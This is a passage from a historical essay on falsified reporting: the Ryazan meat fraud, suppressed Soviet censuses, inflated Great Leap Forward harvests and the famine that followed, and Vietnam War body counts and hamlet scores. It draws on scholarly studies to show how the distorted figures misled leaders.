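The fraud left Ryazan's collective farms almost 350 million rubles in debt, and by the summer of 1960 the region could no longer hide it. Larionov killed himself on 22 September, the day before his expected dismissal. Khrushchev ordered investigations elsewhere, which led to the largest purge of regional first secretaries since Stalin's death. He also dismissed two senior party officials in Moscow. Within Ryazan, the party expelled five leading officials, but nobody faced criminal charges.

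Even then the leadership did not tell the whole truth. It officially maintained that Ryazan had fulfilled two plans, about 102,000 tons, before the cheating began. At least one Politburo-level official, Dmitry Polyansky, knew this was false, because he had told a closed meeting in December that there had been "no second plan, let alone a third". The wider campaign also failed. According to estimates in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Soviet farm output per head was lower in 1965 than in 1958.

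### Why Kirov cheated less

Fear and ambition do not fully explain the fraud, Gorlizki argues, because Kirov province had plenty of both. Its first secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was obsessed with beating Ryazan, and he bullied his officials relentlessly. They bought in nearly as much meat as their rivals but took far fewer of the risks that required false papers. Gorlizki's figures for 1959, in tons, are:

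| | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Meat reported as delivered | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Bought in | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Cattle weighed but kept for fattening | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Non-goods transactions | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

The last two methods accounted for 32% of Ryazan's total and about 4% of Kirov's. Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. A false receipt was safe only if the farm, the shop, the accountant and the district secretary all kept quiet. Larionov had promoted and protected the same people for years, and 15 of the 18 district secretaries he relied on most in 1956 were still in office in May 1960. In Kirov, which had 42 districts, Pcheliakov replaced 40 district first secretaries in 1954–55 alone. His officials had little reason to lie for him, because he would blame them if anything went wrong.

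This complicates the dictator's dilemma. Pcheliakov humiliated people who disagreed with him, so he probably heard little honest advice. But his superiors in Moscow received 5,281 complaints from Kirov in 1960, many about his leadership. A tyrant in the middle of the reporting chain may deceive himself while making it harder for his subordinates to join in deceiving the ruler.

But two provinces are not much evidence. Larionov also had powerful friends in Moscow, and Khrushchev had publicly committed himself to Ryazan's success. That protection might have caused part of the difference even if relations among local officials had been the same in both provinces.

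### What the checking agencies caught and missed

Stalin had assigned a few agencies responsible for planning, statistics, party discipline and police work to tell the leadership the truth. Today a government might count some fields or buildings by satellite, but in 1959 Moscow had to send inspectors. Inspectors from the agriculture ministry caught the Ryazan fraud early, finding deception on 11 state farms that spring. Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow, and the inquiry stopped.

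That October the deputy head of the Russian republic's statistical office, N. Rozov, noticed that Ryazan had reportedly delivered 26,000 tons of meat in under ten days. He sent two officials to investigate. Larionov demanded that Moscow recall them, and it did. The head of the regional KGB wanted to look into anonymous letters about one district, but Larionov refused permission.

In April 1960 a local procurement official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev and the control commission. He described how shops and farms had exchanged papers and money for several days, and asked, "Where is the meat?" The district secretary collected more than 60 signatures denying Evtiukhin's account and held a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked his character. Evtiukhin backed down. In another district, about 60 people signed a letter dismissing a similar warning as slander. Averky Aristov, the senior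 official who supervised the region from Moscow, later asked how anyone could have disbelieved so many comrades. But the signers depended on their district's leaders, so the number of signatures added little evidence.

The inspectors had their own sources, which an independent channel needs, but Larionov could have the inspectors called off. Once the leadership wanted an answer, a commission worked out the tonnages within a few months. The control commission admitted in 1961 that it had received warnings about pripiski (padded output figures) in agriculture but had not compared them or told the party's central committee. In the late 1950s it received over 10,000 petitions a year and investigated about 1,000 of them.

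The agencies did better when the victims could see the fraud. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, though some had no roofs. The residents' anger made the scandal public.

### The census of 1937

Stalin himself was responsible for the most serious falsification. In January 1934 he announced that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. Tolts (2001), in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*, compares this with the statisticians' estimate of about 160.5 million, which showed a fall during 1933. Forced collectivisation and famine had killed about 7 million people. According to the memoirs of Mikhail Kurman, who worked at the statistical office, Stalin told its head that he himself knew which figure to give.

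A census in January 1937 threatened to expose the lie. Kraval' (1937), then head of the statistical office, told Stalin and Molotov in a document translated as *1937 - Report on the Census* that the population was 162,003,225. He blamed the unexpectedly low total on badly kept registers of births and deaths, and attributed losses in some farming regions to resistance by *kulaks*, the party's term for richer peasants. He also pointed out that the population was growing faster than in Britain or Germany. His interpretation was evasive, but he did not change the number, which was very accurate. Tolts shows in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census* that later demographers have raised it by only 0.4% to 0.5%.

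The government suppressed the census. In September, *Pravda* published an official statement accusing the census organisers of "crude violations of the principles of statistical science" (von Geldern, *The Lost Census*). During the Great Terror of 1937–39, the state executed three successive heads of the statistical office and arrested many of their colleagues.

Their replacements took a new census in January 1939. On 10 February they told Stalin that the population was 167.3 million. A month later he announced 170 million, and the published result was 170.6 million, according to *Censuses on the brink of the War*. To reach the published figure, officials included doubtful forms for people census takers had supposedly missed, then added 1% for a supposed undercount. Tolts finds that they moved the forms of 758,743 people, whom he identifies as prisoners in Russian camps, to the totals for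 Ukraine and Kazakhstan. This concealed the camps and some of the population losses in those two republics.

Stalin had the correct figure in 1937, so a more honest adviser could not have told him anything new about the total. The false figures misled some other people, but Time magazine reported in 1939 that the disappearance of the earlier census and its statisticians had raised doubts abroad about Soviet strength.

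### Khanin and Selyunin's recalculation

In February 1987, as censorship eased, the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published an article in the magazine *Novy Mir* titled, roughly, "The Cunning Figure". Official statistics implied that Soviet national income had grown more than eighty-fold between 1928 and 1985, but Khanin and Selyunin estimated that it had grown six- to sevenfold. Khanin had been producing alternative estimates since the early 1970s from the official figures he considered more reliable, according to a letter translated in The Russian Reader's *Russia's Economic Performance*.

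Pripiski alone could hardly account for such a gap. Hidden inflation was a large part of it. A factory that replaced a machine with a slightly different and much more expensive model could record the higher price as extra output. Managers could not have prevented this by reporting their sales accurately, because the error was in how output was measured.

For the years after 1950, the disagreement is smaller. Official figures show national income in 1987 at 10.8 times its 1950 level, while the CIA estimated 5.8 times, using a somewhat different definition. Harrison points out that Khanin's average growth rate for the period was the same as the CIA's, but Khanin thought growth had slowed much more sharply. For the early 1980s, official growth was about 3.5% a year, the CIA's estimate was under 2% and Khanin's was under 1%. Harrison prefers the CIA's figures because their methods are easier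 to check, though he grants that they are imperfect. Soviet leaders could see from their own statistics that growth was slowing, but not that it might have nearly stopped.

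## Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

While Khrushchev was trying to overtake American meat production, Mao Zedong wanted China to develop even faster. In November 1957 he declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. His campaign, the Great Leap Forward, merged farms into huge people's communes. About 41 million workers left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other famine in history.

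Early in 1958, Mao attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, until they confessed to being too conservative. The party also removed Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan province, for doubting Mao's policies. Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, an enthusiastic supporter, to the Politburo. By the time provincial officials reported the 1958 harvest, they had seen doubters punished and a supporter promoted.

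### Record harvests on paper

On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu. A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare, so the claim was about 15 tons per hectare, roughly ten times the average Chinese grain yield that year. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, list the claims that followed. Hubei reported 4,353 jin of wheat ten days later, and Qinghai reported 8,585 in September. Rice claims began at 3,275 jin in July and reached 60,437 in Guangdong on 5 September, or about 45 kilograms per square metre. People called these claims "sputniks", after the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the year before.

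The sputniks came from single fields or communes, but whole provinces exaggerated too. Shandong reported 50 million tons of grain but had harvested about 12.3 million, an exaggeration of 307.8%. Of the 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures, Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4%. Together, the 22 provinces reported about 417 million tons but had harvested 186 million.

The leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was false. On 16 November Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate that allowed for exaggeration. He put the national harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. Statisticians later recalculated it as 200 million, so even Tan's minimum was almost twice the actual harvest. In Prendergast's model of yes men, a superior expects subordinates to slant their reports and corrects for it. Fan and colleagues suggest that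 Mao failed to correct for it because he wanted the harvest to be enormous.

Even a clear-headed leader would have found it difficult to correct the reports, because provinces exaggerated by different amounts. Dividing every figure by 2.25 would have given the right total for the 22 provinces, but it would have put Shandong's harvest at 22 million tons, far more than it really was, and Jilin's at 2.7 million, about half the real amount. A government that set quotas using those figures would still have taken too much grain from Shandong.

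### From false reports to hunger

The state bought grain from the countryside at fixed prices, a system called procurement, and used it to feed the cities, pay for imports and supply provinces that were short of grain. Before 1958 it based each area's quota on normal past yields, but during the Leap it used the harvest it expected.

Suppose a village harvests 100 tons and the state takes 25% of the reported harvest. If officials report the harvest honestly, the village delivers 25 tons and keeps 75. If they report 200 tons, the quota is 50 tons, so the village loses half its crop. If the next harvest falls to 85 tons and the officials report 200 again, the village keeps only 35.

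Across the country, grain output fell by 15% in 1959, but the state increased its procurement by at least 10%. Bernstein (2013), reviewing Zhou Xun's collection of archival documents, *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reports that the state took 39.7% of the crop in the 1959–60 season. After selling some of it back to villages, the state still kept a record 28% of the crop.

The false figures also reduced the amount of food in the country. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, and Mao proposed sowing less grain to rest the soil. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Net grain exports rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959, and were still about 2.7 million in 1960, the worst year of the famine.

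When officials could not deliver the grain they had reported, they had to admit that they had lied or accuse the peasants of hiding it, and many accused the peasants. In Shizhu County, in Sichuan, county leaders beat and tortured party secretaries and accountants from the communes to make them find hidden grain. These men then went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any official who refused to join in the beatings was a "rightist", a charge that could lead to dismissal or death. Investigators later found death rates of 20% to 50% in that commune.

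### Who still had the true figures

Better figures existed in the provinces. The national statistical bureau had no local offices of its own, so it relied on bureaus that local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, recalled advising provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them later. Much of the distortion therefore arose when figures were passed upward rather than when they were collected.

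Beijing had few other ways to check what these officials reported. Qing emperors had checked on their governors by asking for grain prices, but the communist government had closed the private grain markets in 1953, so rising prices could no longer reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the inflated harvest claims known as sputniks. When national leaders toured the countryside, local officials staged what they saw. *Tombstone*, in the London Review of Books, describes militiamen stopping and beating starving people on the roads to the cities, which also kept those people from telling anyone there about the famine.

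Some people wrote letters to higher leaders. The documents Bernstein reviews include six cases of local authorities intercepting letters to Mao, the party's Central Committee or provincial leaders. In Guizhou, a county party secretary told the police to hold back 100 letters. In one of them, a propaganda official wrote to Mao about exaggerated harvests and mass starvation. The authorities publicly humiliated him and sent him to do hard labour. Some villagers in Shizhu walked to other counties to post their letters. Investigators later judged that ordinary people's letters about the violence there had been "fairly accurate".

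### A test of who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues investigated whether the central government knew about the famine while it was happening. They could not observe what officials believed, so they looked at what each level of government did with its grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remainder to sell back to villages and could draw on local granaries without telling Beijing. If officials at either level knew where people were starving and wanted to help, they should have left or sent more grain there.

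The researchers compared provinces from 1954 to 1966 and measured the famine's severity in four ways, using harvests, death rates, the number of survivors born in each year, and child deaths that women reported in a 1988 survey. The table shows their harvest results as the change in grain, in kilograms, associated with each ton by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| | 1954 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 |
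|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain sent out of the province | −279 | +42 | −41 | −119 |
| Grain sold back to villages | +219 | +149 | +110 | +49 |

In 1954, when floods ruined crops along the Yangtze, Beijing took less grain from the provinces with the worst harvests. It made no clear adjustment of this kind in 1959 or 1960, as the estimates for those years (+42 and −41) do not differ reliably from zero. By the other three measures, the worst-hit provinces sent out more grain in 1959. Provincial officials, however, were already selling more grain back to villages where harvests had failed. Beijing did not clearly begin to respond until 1961.

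Provincial officials reacted to the famine about two years before the central government did, which suggests an information gap. Beijing had also shown in 1954 that it could move grain when it knew about a disaster. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and in one version of the analysis the provinces' response in 1959 is too weak to distinguish from chance.

A bigger problem is that the test cannot distinguish ignorance from indifference. Leaders who knew about the famine but cared more about factories and exports would also have left the transfers unchanged. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao's power depended on the peasants, and that he knew famines had brought down dynasties. This argument is reasonable, but the grain data do not test it. Fan and colleagues also mention that a few local officials did report shortages in 1959. Beijing told these officials to solve the problem themselves,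 and some months later they reported that they had, although the famine had grown worse.

### Quotas, careers and targets

Officials could have caused a severe famine without lying. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass death. But the food was in the wrong places and, contrary to what one would expect in a famine, the provinces that grew the most grain per person had the highest death rates.

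Meng and colleagues argue that the state set quotas in advance, took a larger share from productive regions and could not easily change the quotas after a bad harvest. Suppose every region needs 70 tons to avoid famine, and the state plans to leave each one 100. It expects a rich region to produce 200 tons and a poor one 120, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20. Both harvests are then 20% below expectations. The rich region produces 160 tons and keeps 60, while the poor one produces 96 and keeps 76. People starve in the rich region even though nobody has lied. Meng and colleagues calculate that inflexible quotas of this kind explain 32% to 43% of famine deaths.

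Kung and Chen's *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with those led by alternate members, the rank below. Alternate members had more to gain from impressing Mao, because promotion would bring much greater status and privileges, while full members had little chance of rising further. Kung and Chen found that alternate members took more excess grain, and that political rank explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

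The figure of about 16% is no longer safe to rely on. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which published the study, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and said that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, and also found a difference in procurement. The argument about careers may well be right.

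From 1958, the central government also assigned most counties a grain yield target based on their location. All the targets seem to have been unrealistic, but some were higher than others. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2017) compare counties on either side of the lines where the target changed. They estimate that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960. This is a very large effect, given that the national death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960.

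These findings mostly fit together, and Meng and colleagues describe their explanation as complementing Kung and Chen's. But the percentages should not be added up. A village might have starved because officials doubled the reported harvest to meet a target from Beijing, an ambitious provincial leader insisted on collecting the whole quota, and nobody could lower the quota when the crop failed. Removing any one of these causes might have saved the village, so several studies could count the same deaths.

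Meng and colleagues disagree with Fan and colleagues about why the quotas did not adjust. Meng and colleagues blame poor communications and a weak state, and treat rigid quotas as normal in the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues find that procurement rose and fell with harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. After the 1954 floods, for example, the state cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent the province 0.45 million tons. The two accounts are compatible if the state could adjust quotas after a flood, which officials had no reason to hide, but not after a failed harvest that they had reported as a record.

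### What Mao knew

Mao received some accurate news early. In April 1958, before the first "sputnik" harvest claim, the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports describing severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. That October, according to Bernstein, Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan. In an earlier study, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein shows that Mao strongly condemned abuses in late 1958, such as making peasants do exhausting work without enough food or rest. Mao recognised that officials committed these abuses partly because they feared being called rightists. He demanded that the abuses stop, but he would not abandon the Leap.

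In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sent Mao a long letter criticising the Leap and the false harvest reports. Mao took it as a personal attack. He purged Peng and began a new campaign against rightists, in which the party condemned 3.65 million officials. In 1961 the party admitted that 70% of these charges were wrong. One victim was Zhang Kaifan, a deputy governor of Anhui, who had heard rumours of famine there and objected to the province's policies. His superior reported him to Mao, who declared him a member of Peng's clique.

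Peng's letter did not mention the famine, although it is often remembered as the warning that Mao rejected. Ó Gráda (2011) writes in *Great Leap into Famine* that Peng was protesting mainly about the follies of the Leap's first phase. Lushan was still a serious reception failure, because Mao learned that the harvest figures were false and punished the man who told him. The punishment also gave officials across China a new reason to hide the deaths that followed.

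Bernstein argues that Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had learned in 1958. He had seen that pressure on officials led to starvation, yet he increased the pressure after Lushan. In the spring of 1960 he again voiced concern about abnormal deaths, but he did not push hard enough to stop them. This argument is convincing because Mao had good reason to expect many deaths and had made it dangerous to report them, which is true even if he lacked accurate figures in 1960.

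In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, about 14% of the population. It shocked him, though he blamed local officials and class enemies rather than his own policies. He sent senior colleagues to investigate the countryside and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. The guards were an independent source of information that he could have used two years earlier. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, returned to his home district in Hunan in 1961 and became a fierce critic of the Leap.

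The government then acted quickly, raising grain imports from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961 and taking less grain from the villages. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961, even though the average amount of grain left in the countryside was lower. Other causes may explain some of the fall, but it suggests that the same measures in late 1959 could have saved millions of people.

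### Mao's remark about letting half the people die

Some historians think Mao knew much more than this. In *Key Arguments*, Dikötter calls it "largely a myth" that the state took too much grain because it overestimated the harvest, and says this is at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. He argues that in most cases the party knew it was starving people. His best-known evidence is a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, at which Mao told officials to procure up to a third of all grain. According to the minutes, he also said that when food runs short, the state should "let half of the people die" so that the rest have enough.

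Scholars disagree about what Mao meant by this remark. Bernstein considers it hyperbole, since Mao also spoke casually about half of humanity dying in a nuclear war. Shortly after the meeting, Mao worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starving. Schmalzer (2019), in *China's Great Leap Famine*, quotes more of the passage. Mao had been discussing industry's next three months, and had just said that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Leap. The historian Anthony Garnaut concludes that the "people" Mao was willing to starve were industrial projects. Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist who wrote a history of the famine, doubts that Mao said it at all.

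Garnaut's reading of the remark as a metaphor fits the context best, but some people took it literally. A poster that appeared in Shandong soon afterwards said that Mao had ordered half the population to starve.

Mao's instruction to take a third of the grain mattered more in practice. A third of the 375 million tons that Tan had guaranteed would be 125 million tons, or more than 60% of the real 1958 harvest. Mao could have given the order because he believed the false figures or because he did not care what happened to the villages, so it does not show what he knew.

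The cut in sowing is hard to explain unless the leaders believed in a surplus during the winter of 1958–59. It is harder to believe that they were still completely deceived in 1960, when some provinces had begun to admit modest falls in output. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter describes a report of torture that probably reached Mao, but it dates from 30 November 1960, after the news from Xinyang, so it cannot show what he knew a year earlier. Schmalzer sees growing agreement among scholars that the top leaders knew of the crisis and chose to continue. Ó Gráda prefers "culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from deliberately starving millions. That seems a fair description of Mao between Lushan and the news from Xinyang, but not of the whole period, because he knew about deaths from hunger before Lushan and after Xinyang.

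### How many people died

Most estimates of the death toll fall between 16.5 million and 45 million. Ó Gráda puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million. Yang estimates 36 million in an article for the Cato Institute. Dikötter estimates at least 45 million, including 2 to 3 million people whom officials tortured to death or executed. A few writers in China argue for fewer than 5 million because, they say, faulty registration of deaths and migrants created most of the apparent losses.

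Much of the disagreement over the death toll concerns how many people would have died in normal years. In a population of about 650 million, lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand adds about 2 million deaths to the estimated famine toll over three years. Ó Gráda objects to Dikötter's assumption of a normal rate of only 10 per thousand. The rate had probably been about 25 soon after the revolution, and Ó Gráda doubts that the government could have reduced it so far in less than a decade. He also criticises Dikötter for using differences between local archives and published gazetteers to raise another historian's estimate of 32.5 million deaths by about half.

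Foreign governments did not know about the deaths either. Ó Gráda notes that even the China experts at the British embassy in Beijing had no idea what was happening. According to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014), scholars abroad first had a clear indication of the famine's scale in 1981, when the demographer Ansley Coale analysed newly released Chinese statistics.

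## Body counts and hamlet scores in the Vietnam War

American leaders in the 1960s were better placed than Stalin and Mao to get accurate information. Reporters travelled with the troops and could print what they saw, and an officer who sent bad news risked his promotion rather than his life. Reports on the Vietnam War still misled these leaders, or helped them mislead others, largely because of how the military measured success.

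The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to defend its government against communist insurgents, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, and North Vietnamese regulars. Washington never allowed a large invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so the American command in Saigon, known as MACV, relied on attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Officers called the moment when losses would overtake replacements the crossover point. If the enemy could find 10,000 men a month and lost 12,000, its army would shrink by 2,000 a month until its leaders gave up.

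A tally of enemy dead seemed to show progress towards the crossover point, when enemy losses would exceed replacements, in a way that a map could not. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, had made his name with statistical analysis and wanted numbers. Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, doubts that McNamara was the main cause of the military's reliance on statistics, since its briefings stayed full of them long after he left.

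The war provided an example of Goodhart's law before its big battles began. In 1964 American advisers started judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. According to a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols, they then went where fishing boats were crowded together instead of where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong.

### How officers counted the dead

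After a fight, a unit reported the number of enemy bodies up the chain of command. MACV added 28 men for every 100 known dead, and later 35, to allow for soldiers who would die of their wounds or never fight again. At the later rate, an officer who invented 100 bodies removed 135 men from the enemy's army on paper.

Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that superiors radioed him for a body count after a battle and, when he said he didn't know, told him to make one up. Other officers counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers. An officer who reported a low count could be denied promotion. *Douglas Kinnard Army brigadier general and professor dies at 91* (2013) recounts a conversation that Kinnard overheard in Vietnam. A colonel told a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and the general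 replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find, apparently meaning that he could replace the colonel.

Kinnard became a political scientist, and in 1974 he sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, promising them anonymity. 64% completed it. Jones, in an Army War College essay on Kinnard's book *The War Managers*, reports that 61% of the respondents said body counts were "often inflated". Fifty-five percent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American death, a misleading way to estimate progress. Kinnard later told the Washington Post that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the answer they had chosen.

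By 1974 these generals had reason to blame the system for a failing war, but they had run it themselves, so their answers also reflected badly on them. Some commanders had never taken part in the competition. Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he didn't know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". He later became the army's chief of staff, so indifference to the count did not always ruin a career.

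### Operation Speedy Express

Between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division under Julian Ewell fought the Viet Cong in the northern Mekong Delta in Operation Speedy Express. *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, an official American history page from the Vietnam War Commemoration, gives nearly 11,000 enemy casualties, almost 750 captured weapons and about 270 American dead. Wikipedia's *Operation Speedy Express* gives an exact body count of 10,889, 688 captured weapons that one soldier could carry, 60 that needed a crew, and 242 American deaths.

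The division therefore captured one weapon for every 14 or 15 people it reported killing. Captured weapons were a useful check because they were harder to fake than reported deaths. The army said the division killed many people at night or from helicopters, when nobody could search for weapons, and that many guerrillas carried none. An army inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians. If so, the division killed between about 3,900 and 5,900 enemy fighters, or five to eight for each weapon captured.

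The low number of weapons could be explained by invented bodies or by dead civilians, and the two call for different remedies. Honest counting would have eliminated the invented bodies, but if the dead were farmers, an honest count would still have recorded a massacre as progress. David Hackworth, one of the division's battalion commanders, blamed the killing of civilians on its leaders' drive "to have the highest count in the land", according to Knowledge (XXG).

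The division's figures should have attracted attention in Saigon. A book excerpted on Bookmate gives the division's kill ratio as 24 to 1 in the operation's first month, 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April. In the first quarter of 1969, its ratio was twice that of the next best American division. Ewell next commanded II Field Force, a much larger formation.

### Whether the totals were wrong

The total for the whole war may still have been fairly accurate. Moïse accepts that officers exaggerated wildly, but points out that the Americans never saw most of the enemy dead. Artillery and aircraft killed people in places that nobody inspected afterwards, disease killed others, and the communists often carried their dead away. He thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. The Americans claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers were killed from 1965 to 1972. Vietnam's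 government later reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war, though these round numbers are probably estimates too.

War on the Rocks also defends the totals, putting the error at no more than 15% or 20%, but for a different reason. It argues that much of the count came from artillery and bombing, whose results were assessed more cautiously than those of infantry patrols. This is hard to reconcile with Moïse's view that the places shelled or bombed were seldom inspected.

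Even if the total was right, it was a poor guide to how individual units were doing. Suppose 1,000 enemy soldiers die in each of two districts, and the colonel in each finds 300 bodies. One honestly reports 300, while the other reports 1,700. The total of 2,000 is correct, but their superiors will promote the dishonest colonel and copy his methods.

War on the Rocks argues that the real flaw was in the other half of the crossover calculation, the number of men North Vietnam could and would send south. MACV could not learn this by counting bodies. McNamara asked the CIA about it, and in August 1966 its analysts told him that planned US measures were unlikely to deter the North Vietnamese. After the Tet Offensive of early 1968, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that a shortage of men was not limiting North Vietnam's ability to keep fighting.

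### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In 1967 the Americans began to measure the South Vietnamese government's control of the countryside, which was closer to the purpose of the war than body counts were. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, American advisers in each district graded hamlets from A, where the government had nearly eliminated the Viet Cong and provided good services, to E, where the Viet Cong dominated at night. A separate category covered hamlets that the Viet Cong openly controlled. Clerks entered the results into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington.

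The first grades were the advisers' personal impressions, and two studies in 1968 found that these did not always match conditions in the hamlets. MACV's pacification agency then adopted a version designed by consultants. Advisers and their subordinates, working with South Vietnamese officials, now answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstruct how the computer turned the answers into a grade:

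1. For each of 19 topics, it began by treating the five grades as equally likely.
2. It updated those probabilities with each answer, using a table of how often a hamlet of each grade would give that answer.
3. It counted an A as 5 points, a B as 4 and so on down to 1 for an E, and worked out the hamlet's expected score.
4. It rounded that score to the nearest whole number.
5. It combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until a single grade remained.

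Suppose that on one topic a hamlet has a 50% chance of being an A, a 40% chance of being a B and a 10% chance of being a C. Its expected score is 4.4, which rounds to a B. A second hamlet, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, has an expected score of 4.5, which rounds to an A. The two hamlets are almost the same, but nobody reading the grades could tell, because the computer never printed the unrounded scores.

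The tables behind the second step were less scientific than they looked. For one topic, the designers asked officers in the field to estimate the probabilities. The estimates varied widely, and the designers dropped the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest.

Moïse identifies two reasons why the grades were too high. American and Vietnamese officers could influence the ratings of areas they were responsible for, and their careers benefited when those areas improved. The South Vietnamese government also left some hamlets off its lists because the Viet Cong controlled them completely. He still considers the system more realistic than the body count. His figures, converted here to percentages of the hamlets rated, show that it could register bad news:

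| | Graded A, B or C | Under Viet Cong control |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | 33% |
| January 1968 | 45% | 32% |
| May 1968 | 40% | 35% |
| January 1969 | 60% | 25% |
| January 1970 | 81% | 5% |

The grades fell after the communist offensive of early 1968, as they should have. The later rise was partly real, because the Viet Cong had suffered very heavy casualties in that offensive. But the change in scoring may account for some of the jump between 1969 and 1970, and even then fewer than 4% of hamlets had an A. The government also had a policy of "fast-and-thin" pacification, which aimed for some control of many hamlets rather than firm control of fewer. That policy would also have raised the headline percentage quickly, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason.

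David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers collected the answers hastily or left the job to subordinates, and inflated the grades over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that inflation was universal, because scores tended to fall during the years they studied. The historian Gregory Daddis, whose work they cite, thinks the people gathering the data worked hard enough. He mainly faults leaders for relying on summary statistics without asking carefully what the data implied about whether their policies worked. Ben Connable of the RAND Corporation, in *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), goes further and argues that centralised numerical assessment is unsuited to this kind of war, because figures sent up to headquarters lose the local context that gives them meaning.

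### Rounded scores and bombing

The air force used the grades as one factor in deciding where to send planned air strikes. Dell and Querubin realised that the rounding had created something like an experiment. Hamlets just below a cutoff were practically the same as those just above it, but they got a lower grade. Being just below a cutoff raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, compared with an average of 28%. The two groups had been similar beforehand. The cutoffs made no difference in 1969, when the computer was already calculating scores but nobody was sending them to planners.

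Bombing made the hamlets less secure. Compared with no bombing, an average amount of bombing raised the chance of a Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village by 27 percentage points and the chance that the Viet Cong's political organisation was active by 25 points. It lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for guerrilla squads is consistent with an increase of about 5 to 49 points, but nearly all of them are in the same direction.

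Most of these outcomes come from the advisers' own questionnaires, and an adviser might have reported more Viet Cong activity to justify the bombing. However, military records and opinion surveys collected separately show similar patterns. The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade. They do not cover strikes based on good intelligence about a particular target, which would have happened regardless of the grade.

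Bombing made a hamlet less secure, so it scored lower the next quarter and was more likely to be bombed again. Planners could have read each low grade as confirmation that the hamlet was hostile. To discover that their own bombs were lowering the grades, they would have had to compare hamlets on either side of a cutoff, which required the unrounded scores.

### The dispute over enemy strength

The crossover calculation also needed a starting figure for the size of enemy forces. In early 1967 MACV's published total was a little under 300,000. Its estimate of regular troops was based on real research, but most of its other figures were not. From May 1966 to October 1967, MACV kept its count of irregulars (village guerrillas and part-time militia) at exactly 112,760 while reporting heavy enemy losses.

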